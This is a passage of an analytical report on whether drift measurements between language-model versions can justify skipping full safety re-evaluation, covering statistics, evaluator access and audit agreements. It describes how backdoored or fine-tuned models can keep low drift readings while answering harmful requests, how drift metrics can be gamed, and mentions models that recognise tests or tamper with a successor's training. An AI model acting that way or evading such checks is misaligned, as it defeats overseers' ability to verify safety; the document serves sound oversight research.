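In Qwen3-8B, training on 5,000 harmless instructions moved the weights steadily along two such danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. A safety score from an automated judge fell from about 5 to below 1. Two Llama models and a second dataset showed a similar pattern. The total distance the weights move also normally grows during training, so these results alone don't show that direction matters more than size. Wang and colleagues therefore also shifted the weights along each direction without further training. Shifting them along the danger directions reduced safety, and shifting them along the safety direction increased it.

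The safety score dropped only from 5 to 4 while p rose from 0 to about 6, then collapsed even though the movement slowed. This offers some support for waivers, because a model appears able to move a moderate amount with little loss of safety. But a team can't assume that the next update will be harmless because the earlier ones were. If each update moved the model by 2 along the danger direction, the first three together might lower the score by one point and the fourth by much more.

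The most useful experiment compares separate updates. Wang and colleagues scored each harmless training example by how far it would push the weights along the danger direction rather than the safety direction. They divided a dataset by score into five groups of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. Attack success was 71% for the highest-scoring group, then 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% for the groups below it. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, where attack success ranged from 55% to 7% and from 29% to 2%, respectively.

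All five groups had the same number of harmless examples, so a team could not have identified the worst of them from the amount of data or its apparent purpose. But the scores describe training data, not finished models, so they show that direction carries information about safety but not how well measuring p would sort finished updates by safety. The eight random trials by Lu and colleagues are another reason for caution. If harmful changes lie in many nearly perpendicular directions, an update can be harmful and barely move along a danger direction that researchers derived from earlier harmful training.

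### Drift at the final layer on harmful requests

Lu and colleagues' own defence limits drift in just one place. At the end of a prompt, the last layer produces a list of activations h, and the logit of each possible next token t is

logit(t) = h · wₜ

where wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Whatever happens in earlier layers can affect the next token only through h. To begin a harmful answer where the safe model would begin a refusal, an update therefore has to change h. The defence records h for a few harmful requests in the safe model and penalises training for moving it.

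When a tenth of the training data was harmful, this defence kept the harmful share to about 6% on average over four tasks, compared with 71% without any defence, and did not affect task performance. On one task, a single recorded request was enough to reduce the share from 68% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues suggest this works because the safe model's final activations are similar for all kinds of harmful requests, so keeping one fixed also keeps the others fixed. The defence also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B.

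The same penalty failed at other layers. The harmful share was 77% with the penalty at layer 2 and 56% at layer 30, compared with 6% at layer 32, the last layer. Later layers can produce a harmful answer from activations that look safe halfway through the model. A low reading at a middle layer, even one taken on harmful requests, therefore doesn't establish what the remaining layers do.

These experiments used the final layer to constrain training and did not test whether its drift can distinguish safe finished updates from harmful ones. Such a test could miss harm later in a reply, because the final-layer activations at the end of a request determine only the first token. A model could open with an apology and then help. The test could also miss harm that depends on a secret trigger. Lu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to respond to a trigger. Without a defence, it gave harmful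 replies to 3% of requests without the trigger and 66% of requests with it. Because it still refused nearly all the requests without the trigger, its final-layer drift on them might well have been low.

False alarms are likely too. An update that taught the assistant to give shorter refusals would change h on every harmful request without making the model less safe.

A final-layer reading is also very close to a test of behaviour. With wₜ fixed, a change in h matters only through the logits it produces, so internal access adds little for anyone who can already see and compare those logits. Comparing logits can still be more sensitive than counting refusals. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 99.9% to 95%, ten sampled replies will all be refusals about 60% of the time, but the fall is visible in the logits after a single pass.

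### Larger models and other harms

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Han and Takahashi included four relatives of a 27-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues tested their data scores on a 32-billion-parameter model, but tracked movement along the danger directions only in models with 7 or 8 billion. Model size may affect the readings. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuning changed attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) by roughly 7 to 10 on the study's scale in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but by less than 1 in a 7-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, a frontier model could have low readings after almost any update, harmful or not.

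The training also differed from that of a commercial update. Researchers mostly trained small adapters on a few thousand examples, while the June update lasted two weeks and covered many tasks. That update probably also included some safety training. Adding 1,000 safety examples to Du and colleagues' data, with no other defence, cut the success rate of attacks on LLaMA2 from 61% to 35%. Commercial updates may therefore be safer than these experiments suggest for the same amount of drift, but none of these studies measured a commercial update.

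All of them also define safety mainly as refusing or not answering harmful requests. A full re-evaluation also covers dangerous skills and hidden misalignment. If the assistant learned more about pathogens in June but still refused every question about them, its final-layer activations on those questions might barely change. The new knowledge would matter only once someone found a way past the refusals.

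## Can a threshold be set and defended?

Suppose a developer finds a drift metric that imperfectly separates harmful updates from harmless ones. To use it for waivers, the developer has to pick a limit ε, fully re-evaluate every update with a reading above ε, and defend the risk of not fully re-evaluating the rest.

In a hypothetical record of 200 updates, 10 are harmful. Readings are high for 80% of the harmful updates and 30% of the harmless ones.

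| Reading | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: full re-evaluation | 8 | 57 | 65 |
| Low: waiver | 2 | 133 | 135 |
| All updates | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The developer saves 135 evaluations, and the risk among the waived updates is 2 in 135, or about 1.5%, compared with 5% overall.

The size of this reduction depends on both error rates. Low readings occur for 20% of harmful updates and 70% of harmless ones, so a low reading multiplies the odds of harm by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Kaur (2026) makes a similar point about attacks on models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe models and just as often on safe ones, its failure on a new model is no evidence that the model is safe. To bring the risk among waived updates down to 0.1% at the same false alarm rate, the developer would need a metric that gives high readings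 for nearly 99% of harmful updates.

The other option is to lower ε. If readings exceeded this stricter limit for 90% of harmful updates and 60% of harmless ones, the developer would waive re-evaluation for only 77 updates, one of them harmful. The risk per waived update would hardly change, at 1.3%, but half as many harmful updates would go without re-evaluation.

### When a 1.5% risk is acceptable

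Let C be the cost of a full re-evaluation, H the cost of a harmful update that reaches users, and q the chance that the re-evaluation would catch it. Waiving the re-evaluation of an update with risk r pays on average if

r · q · H < C

If r is 1.5% and q is 80%, the waiver is worthwhile only when H is below about 84 times C. For a re-evaluation that costs $1 million in staff time and delay, that means harms of up to about $84 million.

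The average also understates the risk of updates just below the limit. In the example, the looser limit waives re-evaluation for 58 more updates than the stricter one, and one of the 58 (1.7%) is harmful. Waiving re-evaluation for these 58 is worthwhile only if H is below about 73 times C. A developer that estimates the harm at 80 times the cost of a re-evaluation should therefore choose the stricter limit, although the average over all 135 updates seems to justify the looser one.

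A calculation like this suits harms that a company can pay for. For catastrophic harms, a developer would do better to cap the risk regardless of the savings, which in practice means never waiving the tests for those harms.

H also depends on how many people use the update before someone notices the problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If a missed update makes the assistant answer an extra 1.5% of dangerous requests, and 1,000 such requests arrive each day, the assistant gives 15 more dangerous answers a day. If only 1% of users have the update, the increase is about one a week. A phased release lowers H, but only for harms that someone would detect before the release widens.

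The result depends as much on the assumption that 5% of updates are harmful as on the metric. *Alteron* (2026) reports that a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers found regressions in 16 of 81 comparisons, and 11 of the 16 were serious enough to block a release. Classifier regressions are a poor guide to how often language-model updates are dangerous, but they suggest that ordinary updates go wrong fairly often. If 40 of the 200 updates were harmful, using the same metric would waive re-evaluation for 120, including 8 harmful ones. The risk among waived updates would be 6.7%, higher than the 5% risk of an update picked at random in the original example.

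### How many tested updates a waiver needs

A real developer doesn't know the risk among low-drift updates and has to estimate it by fully testing some of them. If a share p of low-drift updates is harmful, the chance of finding none in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence makes this chance 5%, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same bound for software that reads financial documents. Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses the rule's use for complications that have not yet occurred.

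| Low-drift updates tested, none harmful | Highest harmful share not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean results are too few to show even that low-drift updates are harmful less often than the 5% average. Showing that their harmful rate is at most 1% takes 299 results if none are harmful, or 473 if one is. In the hypothetical record, 2 of 135 low-drift updates were harmful, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.6%.

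Few developers could collect this much data from their releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If about two-thirds of updates had low readings, as in the example, a developer working at that pace would need nearly 90 years to collect 299 low-reading updates. It could instead produce hundreds of small fine-tunes, but it would have to evaluate every one in full, and they might not resemble its real updates. The evaluations also miss some harmful updates. If they catch 80% of them, the 1.0% bound becomes about 1.25%.

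Choosing ε from the same data can also make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose the developer sets ε just below the lowest reading among its 10 harmful updates. It then records no misses, because it chose ε to exclude them. If the next harmful update comes from the same source, it's equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. It therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of having the lowest reading, in which case it would usually fall below ε and skip re-evaluation. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 harmful updates.

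*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) studied models that act on their own only when their confidence passes a threshold. Thresholds set without a safety margin exceeded the error rate they were meant to guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations. A more cautious rule cut the average rate of violations from 29–48% to 1.5–2.7%, but it also reduced the number of automatic decisions by 51 to 165 per 1,000. Similarly, to make ε defensible, a developer would set it lower than the data seem to allow and check it on updates that weren't used to choose it.

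The developer also has to report missed harmful updates separately from false alarms, because a count of correct decisions can favor waiving every re-evaluation. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) uses such a count to compare lightweight checks with full re-validation. By that count, the metric in the example is correct on 141 of the 200 updates, whereas waiving re-evaluation for all of them would be correct on 190 and miss every harmful update.

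*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics, such as the rate at which programmers find defects, because no available method gave results that deserved confidence. A drift metric is also an indirect measure, and without a calibration record its results don't deserve confidence either.

### Whether past updates resemble the next one

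The bound in the table assumes that the next update is a random draw from the same process as the tested ones. Model development changes too fast for that to be a safe assumption. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) followed six model families that researchers use to judge search results. Losses of earlier abilities were severe after major overhauls and declined as a model matured through smaller refinements. A limit calibrated during a period of smaller refinements could therefore be much too lenient for the next overhaul.

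The metric's usefulness can also change. Sheng and Lu found that drift in final-layer activations was the most useful extra signal of lost accuracy for two updates on hard mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, it was barely better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.59. They could compute it for only three of their five same-family updates, because the other two changed the number of activations in a layer. They advise calibrating such signals separately before using them in deployment.

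An update may also cause a kind of harm that no earlier update caused. A standard estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds of harm seen exactly once by the number of updates. If 4 of the 10 harmful updates in the record each caused a kind of harm seen only once, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%. That is higher than the 1.5% risk of a waived update, and the developer has no evidence of how the metric responds to a new kind of harm. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) computes an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it, but the bound still assumes that the cases come from a fixed population.

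A developer can reduce these problems by limiting the waiver to one narrow class of update, such as short fine-tunes with a fixed method and similar data. It can also set ε using older updates and check it on newer ones, and keep testing some waived updates in full. Testing a random tenth of the 135 would have only about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two harmful updates, so this is a slow way to discover that the metric has stopped working.

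### Drift that builds up over several updates

Suppose the team tracks the refusal direction, and each of ten updates has a cosine of 0.99 with the version before it, which is a turn of about 8 degrees. If vₜ is the direction after t updates, scaled to length 1, then

vₜ₊₁ = 0.99 vₜ + 0.14 uₜ

where uₜ has length 1 and is at right angles to vₜ. If the changes are unrelated, uₜ is also nearly at right angles to the original direction v₀, because a space with thousands of dimensions has so many other directions available. Each update then multiplies the cosine with v₀ by 0.99, and after ten updates it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If every update turns the direction the same way, the angles add up to 81 degrees and the cosine is about 0.16. The team reads 0.99 ten times in both cases.

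The second case is extreme, but developers often train successive updates towards the same goals. Wang and colleagues saw weights move steadily along one danger direction within a single training run, even though the data were harmless.

The safety evidence comes from the last version that the team fully evaluated, and the bridging premise limits how far an update may be from that version. The team therefore has to measure drift from that version, even if there have been several releases since. With a limit of 0.95, this comparison would trigger a re-evaluation at the sixth update if the changes were unrelated, and at the third if they were all in the same direction. A team that has only the step-by-step readings must assume the changes were all in the same direction and add the angles. A cosine of 0.95 is about 18 degrees, so that team would have to re-evaluate at the third such update.

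A version should become the new reference only after it has passed a full re-evaluation. If the team resets the reference after a waiver, it is again comparing each version with the one before. If the team repeats only the refusal tests, the new version can become the reference for refusals, but the old one remains the reference for everything else. The team also has to recalculate its margin when the reference changes. The invented assistant failed to refuse 0.5% of test requests in March, against a tolerable 1.5%, which left a margin of 1 percentage point. If a later version passes at 1.0%, the margin for the next update is only 0.5 percentage points.

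A developer sometimes needs a new reference even if drift has stayed low, for example after an architecture change that makes the metric impossible to compute. Risk also accumulates across waivers. If each waived update has an independent 1.5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is about 14%. A developer could therefore set a maximum number of waivers, or a date, after which it runs the full re-evaluation regardless of measured drift.

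### When training aims at the metric

Once a low reading saves weeks of testing, engineers have a reason to produce low readings. They can do so directly by adding drift to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ · drift

A larger λ pushes drift lower, so the drift reading partly measures the strength of the penalty. The reading can also miss harmful models, such as Lu and colleagues' models with low drift.

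Suppose a penalty makes readings low for 95% of harmless updates and 80% of harmful ones, without changing how many are harmful. The developer in the example would waive re-evaluation for about 188 of the 200 updates. Eight of those would be harmful, or 4.2%, which is only slightly below the 5% among all updates. In practice the penalty may well make fewer updates harmful, since that is usually its purpose. The developer would still need behavioural tests to find out, because harmful and harmless updates would now have similar readings.

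The overlap can be almost complete if the team measures drift on the inputs that the penalty protects. For example, the weight constraint used by Peng and colleagues keeps the direct effect of weight changes on a chosen set of harmful prompts close to zero by construction. Even with their activation constraint added, the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B rose from 10.5% to 30.8% as the harmful share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%. Training without a defence gave 73% and 82%, so the constraints helped a lot, but they don't guarantee that a model is safe.

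Engineers can also optimise for the metric without penalising drift during training, by retraining until an update passes. If a harmful update has a 20% chance of a low reading, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one low reading. The change-control procedure should require a record of every attempt and of any limit on drift during training. The release team can keep its reference inputs secret from the engineers who train the model, and it must recalibrate ε whenever they start to penalise drift. Theoretical results also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted changes cannot in practice be detected, even by someone with full access to the weights.

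### Which old evidence survives an update

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a way to decide what to reuse. Reynolds calls evidence projectible when it justifies extending a result from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. He treats each extension as a step in an argument, and specifies the system, cases, conditions, measured outcome and period for both the original result and the extended one.

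A waiver for the June update would combine two claims, that the March version refused dangerous requests and that June's activations are close to March's. Even if both are well supported, they may not support a conclusion about refusals in June. If the team measured refusals on attack prompts and drift on spreadsheet questions, the two claims concern different cases. Using the same prompts would fix that mismatch, but the team would still need evidence that a model with activations close to March's will also refuse dangerous requests.

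According to Reynolds, an update reopens only the links whose system, conditions or assumptions it changes. Developers can often reuse task definitions, rules for selecting cases, reference answers, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes "materially". The June team can therefore keep its test prompts and its definition of a refusal, but not the March refusal rate, unless it can argue that the change was immaterial. Reynolds gives no numerical test for whether a change is material. He suggests that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is, and how broad a claim the developer wants to make.

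*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) sorts research findings in a similar way. Results on capabilities and refusals are highly sensitive to a new version, while findings about how people use and trust a system often last longer. Patterns of error fall in between, since a model may keep making the same kind of mistake at a different rate. Iacono thinks a full rerun after every release is often unnecessary, but presents the scheme as a proposal that nobody has validated. The scheme would also save little for a release team, whose most expensive tests mostly concern capabilities and refusals.

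*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) measured the error that reusing old results can introduce. After a model update, its shortcut was to assume that the new version could still solve every programming problem the old one had solved. Over five updates, this cut the text the models had to generate by 83% on average, but it overstated their success rates by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points because it could not detect problems the new version could no longer solve. The proposed remedy is a full test once a year. A safety team using this shortcut would be assuming that the model still refuses everything it refused before, which is what the re-evaluation needs to check.

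Older safety engineering has stricter rules for reusing evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this arguably too strict, since small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. They would count the old evidence in proportion to the engineers' confidence that the new version is no worse, and base that confidence partly on how often similar changes have reduced reliability before. The case for reusing evidence is strongest when the change is an added safeguard that can only block failures, such as a second text filter around unchanged weights, and weaker for two weeks of post-training, which could introduce new ones.

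Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate a replacement system's worst-case expected failure rate from how sure an assessor is that it's no worse than the old system and how many tests it has passed without a failure. In their example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands. The table gives the results for this example. The 2.1% comes from applying their formula to a case they don't list.

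| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.104% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% |

Without tests, the worst case depends mostly on the assessor's remaining doubt, because a replacement that is worse could fail every time. If a well-calibrated drift reading raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 99%, it would cut the worst case from 11% to 2.1%. Ten clean tests without a drift reading would cut it further, to 0.51%, and after 1,000 tests the reading would make almost no difference. These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the system behaves the same in both. A team can't take the second assumption for granted with a model that may recognise tests.

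## Can anyone outside the developer check the measurement?

A drift reading can raise an assessor's confidence in an update only if the assessor has reason to believe the reading. The release team can repeat its own measurement, but a regulator, an outside evaluator or a business customer usually has to trust the company's report. Suppose the maker of the invented assistant tells a regulator that the June version's activations differ from the March version's by 0.02, within the limit of 0.05, and that it therefore skipped most of the re-evaluation. The regulator would need a lot of material to check this, and the company has reasons to withhold most of it.

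Outsiders can check measurements of open models with little difficulty, because anyone can download the weights. Han and Takahashi did this to measure drift in public fine-tunes. But the developers with the longest safety evaluations mostly keep their weights secret.

### What a check requires

The regulator needs both versions of the model, or at least their activations. If the company has deleted the March weights, nobody can repeat the comparison. If the company sends activations it computed itself, the regulator can't tell which models they came from. A company that sent the March activations twice would show a drift of exactly zero. An honest mistake is probably more likely than fraud. The company might have compared June with a minor release from May, which had already drifted from the fully evaluated version.

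Without the reference inputs, the regulator can't tell whether the measurement covered any dangerous requests. It also can't tell how many sets of inputs the company tried. If one set in ten would give a reading below the limit, a company that tries 20 independent sets has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does.

The code and settings matter as much as the inputs. Han and Takahashi got a cosine of 1.00 for an adapter built to weaken refusals because they measured at a layer before the ones the adapter changed. A regulator who saw the cosine without the layer number would have had no reason to doubt the result.

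Finally, the regulator needs proof that the measured model is the one people use. If the company measured the June version on Monday and compressed it on Thursday to save money, the reading might be accurate but would describe the wrong model. Outside evaluators already have this problem with ordinary tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version.

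### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, training checkpoints, versions without harmlessness training, raw reasoning, a switch for the safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, new models with low risk |
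| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the filters in full | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

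The evaluator also learns more about the model at each higher level. At AL1, the developer discloses which areas its fine-tuning and safety training covered, and at AL3 it provides its full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

The levels are meant to make the EU's Code of Practice more concrete. The Code calls for "appropriate" access and mentions activations and gradients only as something evaluation teams may get "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the Code's minimum requirement and AL3 as beyond the state of the art. They add that the Code is open to interpretation and that the levels will need revising.

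At AL1, the regulator's evaluator could compare how the March and June versions behave, as long as the company keeps the March version available. The evaluator could count changed outcomes, for example, but could not compute any of the internal drift metrics.

AL2 allows slightly more. The method in *Diff Mining* ranks tokens by how much their logits rose between two versions. A log-probability is a logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token at that position, so

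log p′ᵛ(x) − log pᵛ(x) = Δᵛ(x) − c(x)

where Δᵛ(x) is the rise in the logit of token v, and c(x) does not depend on v. The tokens that rose most are therefore the same by either measure. An AL2 evaluator could use the method if the developer returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and not only for the few likeliest tokens.

An evaluator needs AL3 access to compute metrics based on activations, such as CKA or the angle between refusal directions. Charnock and colleagues classify some access to activations as grey-box, but they don't include it in their list for AL2. Their list for AL3 doesn't include the weights themselves, so an evaluator with only the access it lists could not compute the distance between two versions' weights.

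### Who decides that an update is minor

Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be suitable for a minor update, but they do not define the term. The definition chosen also determines what the evaluator can check.

If a company calls the June update minor because of the training's purpose, an AL1 evaluator could partly check that, since the developer discloses the areas its fine-tuning covered. If the reason is that benchmark scores barely changed, the evaluator can rerun the benchmarks. If the reason is a low drift reading, the evaluator would need the activations to check it. But the company withholds those because it used the reading to classify the update as minor, so the evaluator lacks the access that could expose an error in the reading.

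A team that measures at the wrong layer, or only on spreadsheet prompts, will report a small change in good faith and offer black-box access. An evaluator who prompts the model for a few weeks might find the problem anyway. But Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model still typically refused openly harmful requests, which suggests the problem would be easy to miss. Under the Code, a developer whose model counts as "similarly safe or safer" doesn't have to appoint outside evaluators before release.

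The evaluator can avoid this circularity by checking the drift reading before anyone settles the access level. The company would give enough access to repeat that measurement, and if the evaluator confirmed the reading, the rest of the evaluation could be black-box. This would fit Charnock and colleagues' scheme, which lets a company combine different levels of access. The check would also be quick, because running two versions of the model on a thousand prompts takes little computing. Under AL1, by contrast, evaluators would get 20 business days, or about four of the ten weeks between Anthropic's recent upgrades. Evaluators of two earlier Claude models got one week.

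If the company refuses even this, the evaluator should ignore the drift reading and judge whether the update is minor by other evidence.

### The case for deeper access, and the objections

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument against purely black-box audits. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off). There are also far too many possible inputs for an evaluator who can only send prompts to cover. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* continued the argument in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues cite it for the view that deeper access can reveal hidden capabilities. Casper and Tlaie both co-wrote the 2026 proposal, so the three works belong to one developing line of thought and are not independent.

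The evidence for white-box access comes mostly from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model, so their conclusion that it would give the most accurate results was partly an extrapolation.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do harm inside the company before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Measurements of drift have the same limitation. Comparing the finished March and June versions does not show what an intermediate version did between them, so even an accurate measurement that found little change would not rule out such harm.

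Developers have serious reasons to refuse deeper access. Charnock and colleagues report that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and might let someone recover parts of the model or even its weights. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of the architecture. Someone who evaluates several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack.

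An outside check also takes resources, mainly staff time. Someone has to set up secure accounts, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, and the few people who know how to do this may be busy with a release.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with methods familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorted visits and non-disclosure agreements. The evaluator can also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. These measures surely help, but a developer that regards its weights as a target for foreign intelligence services may reasonably want stronger assurance that they are enough.

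Checking a drift reading exposes much less of the model than a general white-box evaluation does. With 1,000 prompts and a layer of 4,096 activations, the two versions together produce about 8.2 million numbers, but the evaluator only needs to take away the distance between the versions for each prompt. Those 1,000 distances reveal very little about the weights, so fear of theft is a weaker reason to refuse this check than to refuse free exploration of the model.

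### What the 2026 agreements allow

Outside evaluators' access has grown quickly since Charnock and colleagues wrote. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

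That standard is promising for checking drift because it ties outside evaluators' access to what the company's own staff can do. If Anthropic's risk team can compare the activations of two versions, METR's team probably can too. But a general right to use internal tools is weaker than requiring the company to keep old versions, measure drift at each update and show evaluators the result.

The public would learn less than the evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's research, states its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A published check of a drift reading might likewise include METR's conclusion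 in full, with the layers, prompts and values redacted. Readers would then be trusting METR instead of the developer, which is an improvement, but no one else could repeat the measurement.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. Sam Altman had said OpenAI would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

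| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, tools for independent tests |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Analysis of model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
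| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, safety-case documents |

Goodfire is the best placed of the four to compute a drift reading, because only its terms explicitly cover internals. It is also the least like an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns.

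Apollo Research and METR can work with checkpoints, which would let them compare versions of a model. But sampling from a checkpoint means running it and reading its answers, which supports only behavioural comparisons. It is unclear from the quoted terms whether Apollo Research's testing tools can read activations.

Transluce is the most explicit about its limits. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its published terms do not mention weights, activations or model updates. Its staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An update awaiting release is presumably such a model, so if Transluce doubted a drift reading, it might not be able to tell the public before the launch. It could tell the Safety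 and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report.

In the pilot described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that an update had barely changed the model, Apollo Research could not repeat the claim without that attestation or independent confirmation. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo Research could say so. It considers the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the pilot.

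OpenAI did not ask the four assessors to decide whether an update needs a re-evaluation. The pilots are also short, at four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce. A company that updates its model every ten weeks could release an update just after Transluce's staff had left.

### Updates that nobody has to announce

After an audit ends, the auditor may not find out that the model has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long audit results last when a provider controls the model. The study concerned fairness, not dangerous capabilities. Language models from five providers read startup pitches whose founders differed only in name and university, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini ran the audit three times over 13 months, sending 248,400 requests in total.

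A year after the first audit, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the channel that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. For instance, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

According to Facchini, an audit can expire in two ways. The provider may replace the model behind a name, or it may keep the model but serve it differently, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. The second kind of change would leave the weights unchanged, so a weight distance of zero would be correct even though the model's behaviour towards users had changed. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart, because the name stays the same and nothing in a response shows which version produced it.

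Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Facchini concludes that the provider decides when audit evidence expires and doesn't have to tell anyone. The EU's Code helps only a little. It requires an updated Model Report after a material change, but the report goes to the AI Office and not to every auditor or customer.

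Some findings still held after the models were replaced. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 combinations of model and audit date, including those with successor models, although its size varied. A safety auditor might similarly expect a weakness shared by a whole family of models to survive an update. But that expectation does little to support the invented safety case, which relies on the March version's specific failure rate.

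Facchini recommends auditing a model again when it changes, rather than at fixed intervals, and including with every response a record of the version that produced it. This record is a weak check for outsiders because the provider writes it.

### Checking a reading without taking the weights

Cryptography can make a version record harder to fake. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In March the company would publish

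c = H(W)

where W is the file of weights and H is the hash function. This commits the company to that file without revealing it. If someone later presents a file as the March model, the regulator's evaluator can compute its fingerprint and compare.

A new fingerprint in June would show that the weights had changed but not by how much, because changing even one weight produces an unrelated fingerprint. That is enough for a simple rule that every new fingerprint requires at least the fixed minimum of tests. The company should also commit to its filters and default settings, since Facchini's second kind of change happens there.

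To check the drift itself, the evaluator could choose the reference prompts and have the company run them. The company would commit to both versions of the model before seeing the prompts, so it couldn't train the update to appear unchanged on them. It would then return one distance per prompt.

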